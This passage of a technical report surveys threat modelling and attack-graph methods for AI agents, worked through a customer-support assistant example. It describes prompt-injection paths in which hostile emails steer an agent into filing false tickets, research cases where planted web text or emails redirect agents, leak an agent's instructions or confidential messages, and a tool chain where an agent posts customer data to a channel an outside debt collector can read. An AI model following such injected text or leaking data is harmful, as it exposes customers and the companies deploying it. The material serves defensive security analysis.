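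ThreatFinderAI, the method that developers rated highest in the trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, links a system to published knowledge about attacks. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) converted three public catalogues into graphs: a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS. They linked the entries through common categories of AI asset and stages of an AI system's life. A user draws the system with 72 symbols for AI assets. The tool reads the assets from the drawing and looks up threats to them, then controls that suit the type of asset and the stage at which the threat occurs.

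To test ThreatFinderAI, the researchers used a medical data platform in which four experts had already identified 44 threats. The tool's graph contained 96 threats, including all 44. Seven people with no security background then modelled the platform with the tool, and four of them, including a pharmacist, found every relevant threat. This is encouraging for a first draft of a threat model, but the participants chose from a list that already contained those threats, and the researchers do not report how many irrelevant threats they also chose.

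The graph links catalogues to one system but does not link one team's assessment to another's. This gap matters in the researchers' second test, at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft letters using records from its cloud-based customer database. The tool suggested three main threats. The architect set aside one of them, the theft of records from the database, because the firm already knew about it. If the graph joined assessments, that threat would link to the database's own threat model, where the architect could check what the firm had done about it.

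*ThreatFinderAI*, by von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, includes a demonstration with a customer service application similar to the support assistant. The application has three trust boundaries, around a public web application, the company's private cloud and an outside supplier's language model. One presenter draws all three areas, but in a real company that person would need information from at least two other parties to draw them accurately.

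### Matching identifiers and flows

The easiest way to join records from different teams is to use a shared identifier. If the assistant team and the support team both label the ticket system with its number in the company's service register, a program can merge their two nodes. Often there is no such number, and the same system may be called "ticket system" by the assistant team, "helpdesk" by the support team, and something like "hd-prod-2" in the cloud configuration.

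Uhley's *Mapping Your Way Through Application Security Obstacles* describes this problem at the software company Adobe. He wanted to combine a dozen internal sources of information about the company's services, but they had no key in common. A graph database let him connect any two records by whatever they shared. For one service, his prototype linked the name, code repository, cloud account, web domain and contact details. With these links, a program that finds a flaw in some code can test the website where the code runs and report the result to the right team. This first prototype did not show data flows, so it linked records about the same service but not one service to another.

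A graph database allows inconsistent links and can't verify that they are right. If two teams each have a component called "gateway", matching by name would merge two unrelated services and create attack paths that don't exist. If a match for T were missed, T would appear as two nodes, one that receives tickets from A and sends nothing onwards, and one that displays tickets with no apparent source. Every path through T would disappear. Missed matches are more dangerous because a reviewer who investigates a false path will probably notice the mistake, whereas a missing path makes the system look safe. It would be sensible to have a program propose matches and the owners of both components confirm them.

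Tippenhauer and colleagues' program merges two nodes only if their type and all their fixed data are identical. This avoids most false merges but leaves duplicate nodes wherever someone has spelled a name differently.

Data flows give a second way to match records, because each flow between teams should appear in two assessments. The assistant team lists tickets going out of A, and the support team lists tickets coming into T. A program can compare the network address, the account that makes the request and the type of data in the two records. If all three match, the program keeps one edge and attaches both teams' records to it.

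The flows that don't match are often more informative. Suppose the assistant team lists the flow from A to T but the support team doesn't. The support team may believe that employees write all the tickets, so its assessment won't consider hostile text in them. If the support team lists an incoming flow that no other team mentions, the sender may be a retired program or one that nobody has assessed. The teams may also describe the same flow differently. If the assistant team records that tickets contain customer details and the support team records that they contain no personal data, T may have weaker protection than its contents need. The program should therefore keep both descriptions until the teams resolve the difference, instead of letting the newer one overwrite the older.

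The assessments also differ in level of detail. The assistant team needs only one node for T, but the support team may divide it into a web page, a programming interface, a database and a store for attachments. The graph can keep T as a parent node with the four parts inside it. Until someone finds out which part receives A's flow, the flow ends at the parent, and an analysis has to assume that A can reach any of the four. This assumption produces some false paths but doesn't hide real ones.

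Tippenhauer and colleagues deal with missing detail by arranging device types in a hierarchy. If nobody has described the parts of a specific device type, the program uses the description of the more general type above it. The graph could likewise describe an unfamiliar ticket system as a generic web application until the support team supplied the details. The generic description would need a label so that readers didn't assume the support team had checked it.

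### Recorded assumptions between teams

The assistant team's conclusions about T are in its assumptions, and matching the flow from A to T doesn't reveal them. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* tells people who write web standards to state which assumptions or responsibilities "remain elsewhere", and a team that depends on other services needs to do the same. All three assumptions that the assistant team recorded at the start, about C, K and M, concern services that other teams run.

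*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examines 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one online document service. Master's students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five. The students used 58% of their assumptions to rule threats out, and the experts used 74% of theirs. If such an assumption becomes false, the threats it excluded apply again, but the model may no longer mention them.

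About 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' did not explain what they implied for any threat, so they would have given a later reader little help with this. For example, someone who learns that passwords are no longer encrypted can't tell from the assumption "Passwords are encrypted" which conclusions to reopen. A "relies on" edge from each affected threat to the assumption would show which ones, provided that the team also records the threats it dismisses.

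Only about 12% of the assumptions relied on trust in an outside party. That figure is probably weak evidence about assumptions between teams, because each participant worked alone on a single system for two and a half hours, and the exercise focused on external threats.

Suppose the support assistant's team realises that A might copy a customer's details into a ticket, but accepts this because only staff read tickets. The graph records the decision and its basis as follows.

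| From | Edge | To | Entered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sends data to | T, carrying the customer record | Both teams |
| Threat 1: customer details in a ticket reach a stranger | Threatens | Customer record | Assistant team |
| Threat 1 | Relies on | "Only staff read tickets" | Assistant team |
| Support team | Owns | "Only staff read tickets" | Support team, on accepting it |
| "Only staff read tickets" | Relies on | Staff login on T | Support team |
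| Staff login on T | Mitigates | Threat 2: a stranger reads internal notes | Support team |

Two teams now rely on the staff login. The support team introduced it to protect internal notes, whose disclosure would be embarrassing but not much worse. The assistant team depends on it to protect customer records. The support team can't learn this from its own threat model, but it can search the graph for everything that relies on the login, directly or through an assumption. The search returns Threat 1, and the team that owns it is the one to consult before anyone gives customers access to tickets.

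The support team should own the assumption because it is the team that could make it false. That team should also have to accept the assumption. Until it does, the node records only what the assistant team hopes is true, and the graph should mark the node as unconfirmed. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Shostack that would fit here. It covers what happens if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it and who is following it up.

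Acceptance is of little use if the two teams understand the sentence differently. "Only staff read tickets" doesn't specify whether staff includes contractors at an outside call centre, or whether a customer "reads" a ticket when T emails its text to them. A better version would be "No account outside the employee directory can open a ticket or receive its text". The support team can check that against T's settings and store the dated result as evidence.

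The owner of a popular service could receive dozens of slightly different assumptions from the teams that use it. To reduce the work, the owner could publish a short list of statements it is willing to commit to, and other teams could link to those. A team that needs something not on the list would have to ask for it or manage without it.

### Exchanging models between tools

Teams that use different threat modelling tools need a common file format to merge their threat models. IriusRisk's *Open Threat Model Standard under a Creative Commons License* (2022) introduced a tool-independent format, although IriusRisk sells a threat modelling tool itself. Siddhi and Coles mention the format as a possible common schema for companies that can't standardise on a single product.

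The *Open Threat Modeling Format* specification covers much of the schema above. Every component, data flow, threat and mitigation has an identifier. Each data flow has a source and a destination. Each component has exactly one parent, either another component or a trust zone, so a file can show T with its parts inside it. Mitigations have a state, such as "required" or "implemented".

The specification defines no object for a recorded assumption or an identity, and it assigns an owner to the whole project rather than to each component. Teams can add this information as free-form attributes. The specification's examples use such an attribute for an identifier from a company's register of IT systems. That identifier could serve as the shared key between files, but only if every team stores it in the same attribute. Even the specification uses names inconsistently, calling the receiving end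 of a flow "destination" in its list of fields but "target" in its example.

Converting a threat model between formats can change its meaning. *Threat Model File (TMF) format* contains a table for translating models between tools. According to the table, Open Threat Model has no external entities, so the outside sender O has no obvious place in that format. The table also translates Open Threat Model's "assets" as data stores. An asset in Open Threat Model is a kind of information, so the customer record could become a database in the conversion.

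A more complete format may soon replace both. OWASP CycloneDX is a standard for listing software components, and its developers scheduled version 2.0 for autumn 2026. In the new version, a threat model can be a standalone document that includes trust boundaries, data flows and assumptions. It records the author, evidence and level of confidence for each claim, and can include contradictory claims from a supplier and an auditor. That would suit two teams who disagree about what a ticket contains. An earlier proposal on GitHub also described links from one CycloneDX document to another.

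Narayan (2026), in *Understanding the Map of Threat Modeling Through the Lens of the TM-BOM*, argues for the new TM-BOM format because developers don't open threat models kept in tools they can't access. Customers also have a commercial reason to want portable files, because if their assessments exist only in one vendor's product and that vendor is sold, they depend on the new owner to keep the product going. Fortune (2026) reported in January that ThreatModeler was buying IriusRisk, its largest competitor, for more than $100 million. A common format would not settle which records refer to the same thing, though, because two valid files can still give the same thing different names.

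### One central graph or linked models

A company can keep all its assessments in one central graph that every team edits, or each team can keep its own model and a higher-level model can link them in a hierarchy. SecureFlag's commercial tool *ThreatCanvas* uses a hierarchy. The security team outlines the whole system, development teams take charge of models for the critical components, and the tool links the two levels. SecureFlag claims that this improves collaboration and consistency but offers no measurements.

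The hierarchy handles ownership better because each team maintains the part it understands and can change. It also fits Shostack's preference for being explicit about whose perspective a model represents. Its weak point is the connections between models. No development team owns them, so the security team would have to maintain them, and it may be the last to hear that a flow has changed. A central graph makes the connections visible, but someone can edit a record without realising that other teams depend on it. Dethernety prompts users about shared ownership when they upload a change to a control. It also lets a team keep its model in files next to its code and synchronise them with the graph, so the two designs are not mutually exclusive.

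Controlling access is the harder problem. A central graph of unfixed weaknesses and the connections between them would be very useful to a malicious employee or to an attacker who obtained it. Separate models limit what any one reader sees, but a reviewer can't follow a path through a model they can't read. EchoLeak relied on a Teams service that fetched any address it received. If the Teams reviewers had recorded this as a confidential weakness, a Copilot reviewer still wouldn't have known about it.

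As a compromise, teams could share their services' behaviour, flows, permissions and assumptions, but restrict descriptions of threats and missing controls. Other teams would then see "fetches any address it receives" as ordinary behaviour. This reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it, since a map of flows and permissions helps an attacker choose a target. A small group with access to everything could search for complete attack paths and tell each owner only about the steps that concern them, but the other teams would have to wait for that group.

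Siddhi and Coles call a central platform a core requirement because it lets everyone work from the latest models and threat libraries, but they warn that licence fees for commercial tools can become prohibitive in a large organisation. They accept teams using different tools if the files are interchangeable, which they consider less than ideal but practical when money is short. With free tools, the organisation pays for staff time to maintain them instead of for licences. Whether teams share a platform or use separate tools, staff must still match names and confirm assumptions, and that work may well cost more than the software.

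Nobody seems to have measured whether linking assessments is worth the effort. A fair test would join assessments that teams had already finished separately and count the confirmed threats that appeared only afterwards. It would also record the hours spent on matching and compare the result with what the same teams found by spending those hours in a meeting. Without such evidence, it makes sense to start with the records that cross team boundaries. For the support assistant, these are the five flows, the four assumptions about other teams' services and the owner of each. The teams could leave everything else in their own models until they had a question they couldn't answer from the shared records.

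## Computing attack paths across services from the graph

Once several teams' records are in one system graph, a program can search it for attack paths. The simplest search follows the arrows from every outsider and lists whatever they lead to. This isn't good enough even for the support assistant. The arrow from C to A means that customer records move to A, but someone who steers A through an email can also choose which records move, and no arrow represents that. The program needs rules about what an attacker can do at each point and what each step requires. Applying these rules to the system graph produces an attack graph, which shows which attack steps enable others.

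### Facts, rules and conclusions

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, described a program that does this for company networks, and researchers still build on it. Its input is a list of facts. One fact might be that a certain web server has a certain known flaw, and another that the firewall lets internet traffic reach that server on port 80. Scanning tools supply many of the facts. Rules define how the facts combine, as in this one:

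`netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :- execCode(P, H1, Priv), hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).`

The rule means that P can reach machine H2 through this protocol and port if P can run code on machine H1, with any level of privilege, and the network lets H1 reach H2 that way. The part before ":-" is the conclusion, and the parts after it are the preconditions, all of which must hold. The capitalised words are variables, which the program replaces with any names that fit.

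One rule's conclusion can be another rule's precondition. If H2 runs a service with a remotely exploitable flaw, it follows from a second rule that P can run code on H2 too, and the first rule then applies again from H2. The program keeps applying the rules until they produce nothing new, then compares the results with a policy that lists who may do what with which data. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL found a policy violation, and the administrators took action.

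The rules describe general methods of attack, and individual flaws are facts. A newly published flaw therefore adds a fact without changing the rules, which helps with drift as long as the new attack uses a method the rules already cover. The first version of MulVAL had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data, because the public database it relied on didn't record which data they affected. Leaks and false records are the main worry with the support assistant, so an agent needs new rules. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses language models to draft the rules and MulVAL to apply them. Each step in the output is labelled as a fact or a rule, so a reviewer can check why it is there.

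### The support assistant, worked by hand

Four rules are enough for the six nodes:

- **Text:** If an outsider can put text into a component that sends text to a second component, the outsider's text can reach the second one.
- **Steering:** If an outsider's text can reach an agent, the outsider may be able to steer the agent.
- **Writing:** If an outsider may be able to steer an agent that can write to a component, the outsider may be able to write false content there.
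- **Data:** Data can spread along any flow that could carry it, and anyone who reads a component may see the data that reaches it.

Applied to the five flows, they give five conclusions.

| Conclusion | Rule | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. O's text can reach A | Text | O can email M, and M sends A the text of each email |
| 2. O may be able to steer A | Steering | Conclusion 1, and A contains a language model |
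| 3. O may be able to put false tickets in T | Writing | Conclusion 2, and A can open tickets in T |
| 4. Customer records can reach T | Data | C sends records to A, and A sends tickets to T |
| 5. Staff without access to C may see customer records | Data | Conclusion 4, and staff read tickets |

The first three conclusions form the path from O through M and A to T, which ends in the false refund the assistant team found using STRIDE. The filter in M doesn't break this path. It is safer to keep the path and attach the filter to it as a control that sometimes fails. If the team instead added a precondition to the steering rule, such as "no filter blocks the text", the whole path would disappear as soon as someone recorded the filter as working.

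Removing an edge would break the path, but customers must be able to write to M, and A exists to open tickets. The team can instead limit the harm at the end of the path by having staff check the order in C before they pay.

The graph has no path from C to an outsider. Customer records can reach A and T, but no recorded edge goes from either of them to anyone outside the company. A has no tool for sending email, and the support team has accepted the assumption that only staff read tickets. The result holds only if the list of edges is complete. If T emails the text of tickets to customers, or displays images from outside addresses, an edge is missing and customer records could leave the company. The program should print the assumptions behind a negative result next to it, so the assistant team knows what to ask the support team.

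### Conditions instead of whole states

Each conclusion in the table concerns a single condition. Some early attack graphs instead had a node for every state of the whole system, where a state is a complete list of which conditions hold at a given moment. Three true-or-false conditions allow eight states, and each further condition doubles the number. Such a graph also contains a separate route for each order in which an attacker can take two unrelated steps.

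The difference is large even for small networks. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, cite an experiment with five machines and eight kinds of exploit. Each state consisted of 229 true-or-false values, and the analysis ran for two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. A graph with one node per condition needs at most 229 nodes for the same problem.

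This saving assumes monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses an ability by using another one. The program then needs to establish each condition only once and can ignore the order of events. Ammann and colleagues admit exceptions, such as an exploit that uses up the only free port on a machine, and they don't model the attacker getting caught. With agents there are more exceptions. Staff might block a sender after the first strange ticket, or a long email might push an earlier instruction out of the model's context window. In such cases the graph includes paths that an attacker couldn't complete, which is better than leaving out paths that work.

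Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried a state-based tool on ten machines with five flaws each, and it took about 15 minutes and produced ten million edges. Their extended version of MulVAL, which uses single conditions instead of states, handled 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary computer of the time. Its running time grew between the square and the cube of the number of machines, so doubling the number of machines made it take four to eight times as long.

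A small graph can contain a huge number of paths. An attack with 20 stages and two alternatives at each has about a million paths through only 40 nodes. Listing paths one by one overwhelmed the original MulVAL on a real network of only 20 machines. A company is therefore better off using the graph to answer specific questions, such as whether any outsider can obtain customer records, than listing every path.

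### ATAG: agents and model versions as facts

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to multi-agent applications. It adds facts for the agents and the connections between them, and reuses two of MulVAL's names with new meanings.

| Fact | Meaning in ATAG |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent` | The agent receives the user's request |
| `outputAgent` | The agent produces the final text or action |
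| `execCode` | The agent can use a certain tool |
| `hacl` | One agent communicates directly with another |
| `dataFlow` | One agent's information reaches another indirectly, for example through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | The agent exchanges data with an outside system, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine` | The agent runs on a certain model version |
| `vulExists` | That model version has a certain known weakness |
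| `missingGuardrail` | The agent lacks a certain protection, such as a check on its input |

The facts about communication between agents also include the channel, which can be temporary memory, memory that lasts between runs, or a direct link from one agent's output to the next agent's input.

Conventional software has a public register of flaws, CVE, which includes EchoLeak. Gandhi and colleagues knew of no equivalent for language models, so they started a database. It had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the technique, the tools involved, the property threatened and, if measured, the success rate. In one record, a poisoned document in a knowledge base worked against a small Llama 3 model 64% of the time. Another record, for an attack the researchers ran on GPT-4o mini, has no success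 rate.

Linking weaknesses to model versions lets ATAG fill in the `vulExists` facts by looking up each agent's model, but it also creates a new way for the analysis to go out of date. When a supplier releases a new version, the database has no records for it, so every path that relied on the old version's weaknesses disappears. The graph looks safer because nobody has tested the new model yet. A better default would be to assume that a new version has its predecessor's weaknesses until tests show otherwise.

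It is also unclear how much the model version matters. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that success rates differed only marginally between GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, but substantially between types of attack. It concludes that success depends on missing checks between agents and that changing the model makes no difference. The formula behind this conclusion leaves out the model, so it is not independent evidence. Tests with a different method, described below, found a fourfold difference between models. A useful database would probably need general entries for each type of attack, with success rates for particular versions where someone has measured them.

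Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications, both using GPT-4o mini for every agent. The first was a trip planner in which one agent works out the destination and dates, a second then researches the city online, and a third writes the itinerary. The researchers planted an instruction in the request that sent the second agent to a malicious website. Hidden text on the site then led the third agent to include a dangerous location in the traveller's plan. ATAG's graph of this attack has 12 facts, three rules and three conclusions. The conclusions are that the first agent is open to prompt injection, the second can act beyond its purpose, and the third can give out misinformation.

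The second application answers emails. An orchestrating agent assigns work to four others, which fetch messages, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency, and write and send replies. The researchers, acting as outsiders, used one email to obtain the sorting agent's instructions and another to obtain details of confidential messages in the mailbox. In the graph, the path to the data leak passes through five intermediate conclusions. One of these, the leak of the agent's instructions, is itself a harm.

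Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated. But they wrote the rules for these attacks, and some of the rules' conclusions, such as "vulnerable to malicious mail fetch", hardly apply to anything else. The case studies show that the rules can represent a known attack, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. For a fair test, the researchers would have to finish the rules first and then apply them to an application that someone else had attacked.

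The email graph also has an odd starting point. Its first conclusion, on which all the others depend, is that the orchestrating agent is open to prompt injection. That agent receives the user's request, but the attacker's text arrives by email. If the developers added a check on users' requests and recorded it as the orchestrating agent's input check, all the paths would disappear from the graph, even though hostile emails would still arrive.

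The trip planner shows how fragile exact matching can be. In the published facts, the research agent's name has two spellings, presumably to save space on the page. If MulVAL received the facts in that form, it would treat the two spellings as two agents and miss the path to the false itinerary.

### HarmFlow: matching one tool's effects to another's needs

Writing rules for each kind of attack would be slow for a company whose agents use hundreds of tools. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to list each tool's preconditions, its effects and the harms that could follow. For example, a tool that shares files needs an existing document, a recipient and an account with permission to change the sharing settings. Its effect is that the recipient can open the document, and the possible harm is that confidential information reaches the wrong person.

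The model then compares tools in pairs and draws an edge from one to another if an effect of the first can meet a precondition of the second. For example, it draws an edge from creating a document to sharing it, because the sharing tool needs a document. Reading a document doesn't meet the precondition of having permission to change its settings, because it doesn't give anyone that permission. Jung and colleagues call the result the HarmFlow graph.

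An edge in HarmFlow guarantees less than a MulVAL rule. In MulVAL, a conclusion follows only when all the preconditions hold, but HarmFlow adds an edge when it finds a single match. For example, it links the tool that creates documents to the sharing tool even if the agent has no account with permission to share them. Jung and colleagues say that an edge doesn't guarantee that the next tool will run.

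The graph covers 30 simulated services that a personal agent might use, including email, payments and healthcare. It has 914 tools and 29,367 edges, which is about 3.5% of the possible pairs and an average of 32 outgoing edges per tool. If every tool led to 32 others, there would be about 34 billion eight-tool sequences from any starting point, so the system samples paths at random, working backwards from a tool that could cause a chosen harm. For each path, a model then invents a harmless user request and a starting situation in which carrying out the request could go wrong.

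When a path leads to harm, the system tries variations that replace the path's nonessential tools. When a path gets stuck, the system adds the missing precondition to the graph and rebuilds the earlier steps. Variations on harmful paths caused harm in 27.7% of scenarios, repaired paths in 15.5%, and random paths in 18.0%. The result for repaired paths is respectable because none of them had caused harm before, and it suggests that running paths can correct the graph as well as test it.

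Jung and colleagues compared X-AgentRed with two earlier methods that don't use such a graph. STAC builds chains of individually harmless tool calls, and TRACE splits a harmful task into smaller ones. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents. A scenario counted only if two AI judges both confirmed that harm had occurred, that its cause was plausible and that the user had asked for nothing harmful.

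| Model running the agent | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| Average | 2.7% | 10.5% | 19.2% |

X-AgentRed also used 41.5% of the tools on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. This is arguably the more important result for a threat model, because a method that keeps reusing familiar tool combinations will miss connections that nobody thought of.

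One of the harmful paths resembles a problem the support assistant could have. A user asked an agent to sort out a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent gathered the customer's contact details, payments and internal notes from several services, then posted them in a chat channel that the company shared with an outside debt collector. Every action was part of the job, but the harm depended on who could read the channel, just as the safety of A's tickets depends on who can read T.

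The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Accepting either judge's verdict instead of requiring both would raise X-AgentRed's results by 15 to 30 percentage points, to 60.8% for GLM-5.2. The judges found evidence of harm from the user's first message in only 1.1% of all scenarios, although 19.2% ended in confirmed harm. In most harmful scenarios, therefore, the harm emerged after follow-up messages that the testing system adapted to the agent's replies, and real users would probably not steer an agent so persistently. A language model simulated all the services, each configuration ran only once, and the three methods did not get equal computing power. The results are good evidence that the graph helps testers find harmful combinations, but they don't show how often such combinations occur at a real company.

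### G-CTR: a graph of what testers tried

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) works from the logs of an AI agent that is testing a system's security, whereas ATAG and HarmFlow work from descriptions of a system. Its method, G-CTR, uses a language model to read the log and draw a graph of what the agent found and how one discovery led to another. G-CTR then calculates the best strategy for each side in a game where an attacker chooses a path and a defender chooses which nodes to inspect. It gives the agent a summary to guide its next steps. In 44 runs of one exercise, this guidance raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%.

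In five exercises, the generated graphs had 6 to 15 nodes, and 70% to 90% of the nodes matched those in graphs by two outside experts. The model produced its graphs at least 60 times faster than the experts did. But attack paths also depend on edges, and matching nodes doesn't show that the edges are correct. The model also draws a different graph each time it runs. The program then edits the graph, for example by removing dead ends without a vulnerability and by joining separate pieces to a single starting point with artificial edges. It limits every graph to 25 nodes, however long the log is.

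Each edge has a score for the effort an attacker needs, based on the length and cost of that part of the log. The paper contradicts itself on whether a high score means more effort or less, though according to its formulas it means less. This is worth checking before using the scores to decide what to fix first, because reading them backwards would reverse the order.

A G-CTR graph can't contain a path the tester never approached, so it is poor at finding connections between services that nobody has examined. Its strength is that it draws on recorded attempts. For the support assistant, a tester's log could show that a hostile email produced a false ticket, which would support the first three conclusions in the hand-worked table. If the tester never looked at how T displays images, the log would contain nothing about a leak from C.

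### A computed path is a hypothesis

A computed path follows from the recorded facts and the rules, and either can be wrong. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with real attacks. The researchers set up 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations, and two teams of security specialists attacked them for two days. The researchers gave MulVAL the network settings and a commercial vulnerability scanner's results, and used it to predict which machines an attacker could fully control.

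| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers took over 8% of the machines that MulVAL classed as vulnerable and 29% of those it classed as safe. The 74 apparent false alarms are hard to interpret, because the attackers might have succeeded with more time or different methods. The 34 missed machines are clear errors. The scanner had overlooked the flaw that the attackers used on each one, but when the researchers added those flaws by hand, MulVAL still got 27 of the 34 wrong. It treated remote exploits as giving an attacker only limited access, although these exploits gave full control. After the researchers corrected that too, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks.

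This was a single test of one tool with one scanner, on unusually vulnerable networks. But neither error is specific to that software. One was a missing fact and the other was a rule with too weak a conclusion, and both made dangerous machines look safe. Making the rules more cautious also produces false alarms. When the researchers counted any level of access as a success, MulVAL covered all 40 machines but also flagged most of those that the attackers never took over.

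Agents add uncertainty because their behaviour varies between runs and they choose some of the connections themselves. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated analysis of 90,200 tools on 10,121 Model Context Protocol servers. Some links between independently made tools exist only when a model or user uses one after the other, so the analysis has to propose these links without having observed them. It keeps its reported findings separate from those it has confirmed by running the tools in an isolated sandbox.

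The support assistant's graph needs the same distinction. The team should first label the path to a false ticket as computed, then change the label when someone reproduces the attack in a test copy of the system. A failed attempt doesn't rule the path out, so the team should keep it in the graph and record the date, the model version and the number of attempts.

### Multiplying the success rates of separate steps

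Teams with many attack paths need a way to rank them, and one option is to multiply the success rates of the steps, as ATAG does. It takes the rate for each weakness from its database, multiplies the rates of everything a step requires, and carries the result forward to the next step. The final number is the risk of the whole path. Gandhi and colleagues don't report these numbers for their two case studies, so readers can't compare the predicted risks with how often the attacks worked.

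Multiplication is correct if each rate is measured under the right conditions. For three steps, the formula is

P(all three) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second rate must come from cases in which the first step had already succeeded. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories in agents, follows this rule. It measures how often the attack stores a memory, how often the agent retrieves the memories that the attack stored, and how often it uses those it retrieved. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same warning for reasoning in several stages: a rate measured on standalone inputs may not hold for whatever an earlier stage produces.

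The error can be large. Suppose the mail team tests the filter in M with 100 hostile emails, and it misses 20. The assistant team sends the same 100 emails directly to A, and A obeys 30. Multiplying 20% by 30% gives an attack success rate of 6%. But the real rate could be anywhere from zero, if A obeys none of the 20 emails that the filter misses, to 20%, if it obeys all of them. The two measured rates would be the same in either case. An attacker who can experiment will look for emails that get past the filter and that A obeys, so 20% is the safer estimate.

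The problem is worse when several steps rely on the same weakness. In ATAG's email responder, all five agents run on the same model, and three of the rules require the same weakness, a tendency to drop earlier instructions in favour of new ones. If each of those three steps worked half the time, all three would succeed 12.5% of the time if they were independent, but 50% of the time if an email that fools one agent always fools the others.

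If steps were independent, long paths would also be much less likely to succeed than short ones. With a 90% chance at each step, a four-step attack would succeed 66% of the time and a 12-step attack 28%. Jung and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a path's planned length and how often it caused harm. Their paths used different tools and the agents could retry failed steps, so this finding doesn't refute multiplying the steps' probabilities, but it is a reason not to rank a path low just because it is long.

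A low success rate per attempt can also make a system seem safer than it is, because an attacker can easily send more emails. If 50 different emails each had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 95%.

For the few paths that could cause serious harm, it is better to measure the whole path at once. The assistant team can send varied hostile emails through a test copy of M, with the filter switched on, and count the false tickets that appear in a test copy of T. That gives one rate for the whole path without assuming anything about how its steps are related.

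## Building the graph from code, configuration and observed traffic

The support assistant's graph has five data flows, and someone had to enter each by hand. A company with hundreds of services can't keep a graph current this way, because every team would have to remember to record every change. Much of the information already exists in files and logs that a program can read.

| Source | What it can show about the support assistant | What it misses |
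|---|---|---|
| Source code | The tools A can call, and the services behind them | Which version is running, and what A's account may really do |
| Deployment files, which tell a hosting platform what to run | Which services exist, in which network zone and with what settings | Connections set up only in code, and changes made by hand later |
| Network traffic | Which services exchanged data, and when | What the data meant, and anything that didn't happen during the recording |
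| Identity and permission records | Every account and outside app that can reach C or T | Whether anyone uses the access, and for what |
| Agent logs | Which email led to which lookup and ticket | Actions A could take but hasn't taken yet |

Attack paths depend on what could happen, which is described in code, deployment files and permission records. Traffic and agent logs record only what did happen. If A's account has permission to change records in C but has never done so, a graph drawn from traffic alone would omit that permission, and an attacker who steered A could still use it. Traffic is more useful for finding connections that nobody wrote down, such as a script that someone runs from a laptop.

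### Data flow diagrams from source code

*Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java* (Schneider and Scandariato, 2023) presents Code2DFD, a program that draws a data flow diagram from a microservice application's files. Microservices are small programs that run separately and call one another. (Simon Schneider is not the consultant who proposed the five zones for agents.)

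Code2DFD starts with build and deployment files, which usually list the services. It then searches the code for commands it is programmed to recognise. For example, `@FeignClient(name = "account-service")` sets up calls to account-service, so the program adds a flow between that service and the one whose code contains the line. Other connections use names that a developer chose, such as the name of a message queue. The program extracts the name from a command it recognises and searches the rest of the code for it. Every item in the finished diagram links to the file and line it is based on, so a reviewer can quickly check a doubtful flow.

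The researchers tuned the program on seven open-source applications and tested it on ten others, comparing its output with diagrams they had drawn by hand. On average, 93% of the items it extracted were correct (its precision), and it found 85% of the items in the hand-drawn diagrams (its recall). It found all 70 services but missed 29 of the 181 data flows. Recall was lowest, at 75%, for notes on security features such as authentication, because developers configure these in many different places. A run took four seconds on average, fast enough to repeat after every code change.

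Some of the errors were flows pointing the wrong way, which matters when a program computes attack paths. If the arrow from M to A were reversed, an outsider's text would never reach A in the graph, and the program would miss the path to a false ticket.

Other extraction programs did much worse than Code2DFD. In *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024) ran nine programs on the same 17 applications. Code2DFD had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.86. Its lead is partly due to seven of the applications having been used to tune it, but the gap was large. Eight of the programs were supposed to find connections between services, but three found none and two found fewer than ten out of 385. Another found 279 of 324 connections but also reported 432 that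 didn't exist. Combining four programs raised the F1 score to 0.91.

Both studies suggest that a company can trust an extracted list of services more than an extracted list of flows. The applications were small, with at most 17 components, and all used Java and the same family of libraries. A company that works in several languages would need new search rules for each.

### Agents in source code

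Code2DFD would miss most of what matters about A. Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that connects the model to its tools. A conventional analysis treats a line such as `tools=[send_email]` as an ordinary list and misses that the framework uses it to let the model send email whenever it outputs a call to that tool.

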